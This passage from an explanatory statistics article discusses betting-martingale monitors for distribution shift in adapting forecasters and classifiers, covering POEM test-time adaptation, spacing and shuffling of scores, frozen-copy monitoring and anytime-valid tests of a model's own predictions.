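| TiRex | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
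| Chronos-2 | 0.16 | 5.75 | 8.74 | 2.33 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 1.63 | 0.32 |

The full response increased the error in all 20 runs for each model. Without the reset, the response helped two of the three models, but leaving the forecasts alone would have been better still.

Corrupted readings gave similar results. In one test with immediate labels, the readings stuck at one value for 5% of a transformer stream. The error rose by about a quarter without a monitor and to about 18 times normal with the full response. When the same stream had isolated spikes instead, the error with the full response was nearly eight times normal. A simple rule that limited the effect of extreme errors, with no martingale, kept it within 1% of normal.

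These results partly reflect a weak adapter, which did worse than the frozen model in 29 of 30 comparisons with realistic delays. Another published method, ORCA, improved on the frozen model in all 12 comparisons outside the weather stream. But the martingale also crossed 20 in all 45 runs on ORCA's errors, so the guarantee can fail even when adaptation helps.

### Letting the martingale steer the adaptation

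Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, use a martingale to control how a classifier adapts, instead of waiting for an alarm. Their method, POEM, needs no new labels. It uses the entropy of each prediction, a measure of the classifier's uncertainty:

Z = −(sum of q log q over the classes),

where q is the probability the classifier gives to a class. With two classes, a 50–50 prediction has an entropy of about 0.69 and a 99–1 prediction about 0.06.

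Many earlier methods adjust a classifier to minimise the entropy of its predictions, because confident predictions are often right. But a classifier can also reach low entropy by always predicting the same class with complete confidence. Bar and colleagues demonstrate the problem with two overlapping groups of points centred on −1 and 1, where the best boundary is at 0. Even without a shift, minimising entropy moves the boundary until every point falls in one class.

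POEM instead tries to restore the distribution of entropies that the original classifier had on source data, meaning data like those it was trained on. Let F be the cumulative distribution function of those entropies. For each new image, the method does the following:

1. It predicts the label, computes the entropy Z and converts it to u = F(Z). If the new entropies follow the old distribution, u is uniform between 0 and 1.
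2. It multiplies the wealth by 1 + ε(u − 0.5), with a stake ε that depends only on earlier images.
3. It uses the bet to choose a target entropy that would have earned the gambler less money.
4. It changes the classifier's parameters slightly to bring the entropy closer to the target.
5. It updates the stake.

A bet can supply a target because it is nonnegative and averages 1, so it is also a probability density. If u has this density, applying the corresponding cumulative distribution function to u makes it uniform again. With ε = 1, for example, the gambler bets that entropies have risen, and the function maps u = 0.9 to 0.855. The target is then the entropy that 85.5% of the source entropies fall below. When the stake is zero, the target equals the current entropy and the classifier does not change.

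In the example with two groups, POEM leaves the boundary near 0 if the data haven't changed. If both groups move right by 1, it moves the boundary with them and largely restores the original accuracy. Bar and colleagues also tested it on corrupted photographs and on OfficeHome, a collection of images of everyday objects in different styles. They report that it improved accuracy under shifts, often by more than the leading methods that minimise entropy, and preserved accuracy and calibration when there was no shift.

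POEM assumes that the shift alters the inputs, for example by blurring them, without changing their correct labels. An ordinary influenza season doesn't fit this assumption. If more patients are ill, the clinic may see more difficult cases, and the classifier should be less certain. POEM would push the classifier's uncertainty back towards the summer level. It also can't detect a switch to a more sensitive assay, because it never uses the laboratory results.

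The wealth is also not a reliable test of whether the data have changed. Once a chance fluctuation has altered the classifier, its entropies may no longer follow F even on source data, so the next bet can be favourable without any shift. Bar and colleagues also have to estimate F from a finite set of held-out images, which introduces the same lasting bias as an ordinary fixed reference set. These problems matter less for steering the adaptation than for raising an alarm, because a small mistaken bet leads to only a small adjustment.

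Dependence could be more serious. If the images are consecutive video frames, a run of uncertain predictions may lead the classifier to adapt to a passing cloud. Han and colleagues tested an assumption of this design, and they describe POEM as an example of it. But they used forecasts and a different adapter, so their results don't show how POEM would perform on dependent images.

### Spacing the forecasts apart

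The simplest remedy for overlapping labels is to score only every 96th forecast, so that no two scores share a reading. Han and colleagues prove that this restores the cap on false alarms if the noise is independent and the scores are computed from the true forecast and noise level. The proof doesn't cover a model that keeps learning, because each score then depends on all the earlier readings through the model's parameters.

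This leaves the monitor with one of every 96 scores, or one every four days for hourly forecasts. If one bet can multiply the wealth by at most 1.5, reaching 20 takes at least eight scores, or about a month.

On the real streams, Han and colleagues selected every 96th score from the adapter's record, starting from each of the 96 possible points. The wealth crossed 20 in 3% of these sequences with immediate labels and in 4% with delayed ones. It crossed 20 in 63% and 67% of sequences with the same number of consecutive scores, so the improvement didn't come only from having less data. On the weather stream, the wealth still crossed 20 in 13% and 19% of the spaced sequences. Spacing helped far less with the frozen models, where the wealth crossed 20 in 26 of 45 runs. Those models' errors contain seasonal patterns and slow changes that last much longer than 96 steps.

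### Shuffling within batches

A clinic could also collect errors in batches and shuffle each batch before passing it to the monitor. This removes short-term patterns but keeps differences between batches. Han and colleagues did something similar to find out where the dependence came from. They shuffled the frozen models' errors among the forecasts in blocks of different lengths, then ran the adapter on the result. The table gives the number of runs, out of 45, in which the standard martingale crossed 20.

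| Block length | Duration with hourly data | Immediate labels | Delayed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shuffling | – | 45 | 45 |
| 192 | 8 days | 24 | 27 |
| 512 | 21 days | 24 | 24 |
| 2,048 | 85 days | 9 | 10 |
| Whole stream | – | 5 | 8 |

About 2 runs in 45 would cross if the cap held. Shuffling in blocks of 85 days still left four to five times as many crossings, and a clinic that did this would have to wait up to 85 days to examine an error. The crossings that remained after shuffling the whole stream all came within the first 307 steps. The experiment doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of shuffling, because it also separated each forecast from its own error.

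Shuffling within batches doesn't make a sequence exchangeable in general. Suppose the hourly errors are large for exactly 12 hours of each day and small for the other 12, and the clinic shuffles each day separately. A gambler who has seen the day's first 23 errors knows whether the last is large or small. She can double her money each day by betting on that last error, and have 128 times her starting wealth after a week. Simple bets wouldn't exploit this pattern, but the clinic can no longer rely on a cap that holds for any bet.

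### Monitoring a frozen copy

If a model keeps learning, the clinic can run an unchanged copy of it alongside and monitor the copy's errors. Because the copy doesn't learn, it can't absorb a shift or create drift. Han and colleagues tried this with a live detector that used every 96th score from the copy. After a sustained change, the detector raised an alarm in 43 of 45 runs, typically after 405 steps with immediate labels and 501 with delayed ones. It also raised an alarm on 8 of the 45 unaltered streams. The copy's errors are still dependent, so the guarantee on the detector's average run length doesn't apply.

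The clinic has to run two models, and an alarm from the copy may mean that the data have changed in a way the learning model has already handled. Han and colleagues also tried pausing the adapter after an alarm, or switching to the frozen forecast. Either response protects the forecasts from corrupted readings but also keeps the adapter from learning about a real change.

The frozen copy is useful even without an alarm. Han and colleagues combined its forecast with the adapter's, giving more weight to whichever had made smaller errors so far. With delayed labels, the adapter alone did worse than the frozen copy on every stream, but the combined forecast's error was typically within 0.3% of the frozen copy's and at worst about 18% above it. This safeguard depends on correct readings. When the readings were wrong by a constant amount for a while, the weights favored the forecast closer to the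 wrong readings.

### Testing the model's own predictions

The last remedy is to test a model's predictions instead of exchangeability. If the model predicts the probability of each possible next observation, given everything that has happened so far, the gambler can bet against those predictions. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach for models of agents that act in an environment. Observations may depend on the whole past, and their probabilities may change over time, as long as the model's predictions allow for this.

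Because no model learned from limited data is exactly right, Kurečka and colleagues let it give a range of probabilities. In their example, an agent moves left or right along a line, and the model predicts that each move succeeds with a probability between 65% and 85%. A bet on a move to the right pays 1.1 if it succeeds and 0.4 if it fails. The expected payoff is highest when the success probability is 85%:

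0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995.

The gambler therefore cannot expect to profit from the bet under any prediction the model allows. This holds at each step, given the history, so the gambler's wealth is a test supermartingale and Ville's inequality bounds the probability of a false alarm. The argument does not rely on reordering the data.

Now suppose an unmodelled wind blows to the right, so that moves to the right succeed 95% of the time and moves to the left 55% of the time. The bet's expected payoff on a move to the right is now 1.065, and the gambler's wealth typically reaches 100 after about 103 such moves.

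Whether the gambler can detect an error depends on what information the bets use. If the agent moves left and right equally often, 75% of its moves succeed, which is what the model predicts. To detect the wind, a monitor therefore needs to record the direction of each move as well as whether it succeeded. Kurečka and colleagues let users choose which features of the history the bets depend on, and they average over many ways of using those features. In 925 tests across 23 environments, their monitor detected errors in the model considerably faster than earlier monitors, and it missed fewer of them when it had richer features.

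They also prove that, for models of this kind, any monitor with a valid cap on false alarms can be replaced by a betting monitor that is never slower. Under exchangeability, by contrast, a gambler who sees the raw data can't win. The difference is that the model here allows or forbids each next step separately, so switching between permitted distributions partway through always gives another permitted distribution.

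The theory requires a finite number of possible observations, but a similar test works for the clinic's temperature model if the model predicts a full distribution for the next reading. If every forecast is correct given all the earlier readings, each PIT (the score that Farran's monitor ranks) is uniform regardless of those readings. The gambler can then bet on the PITs without ranking them, even when the readings depend strongly on each other.

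This works only for forecasts of the next reading. When the model forecasts four days ahead, it makes many new forecasts before the first one can be checked, and their errors are correlated even if every forecast is correct.

Because it relies on ranking, an exchangeability test does not raise an alarm about a model that was always slightly overconfident. A test of the predictions themselves eventually will, even if nothing has changed and the forecasts are still useful. Wider ranges of probabilities make these alarms less likely, but they also allow larger shifts to go undetected.
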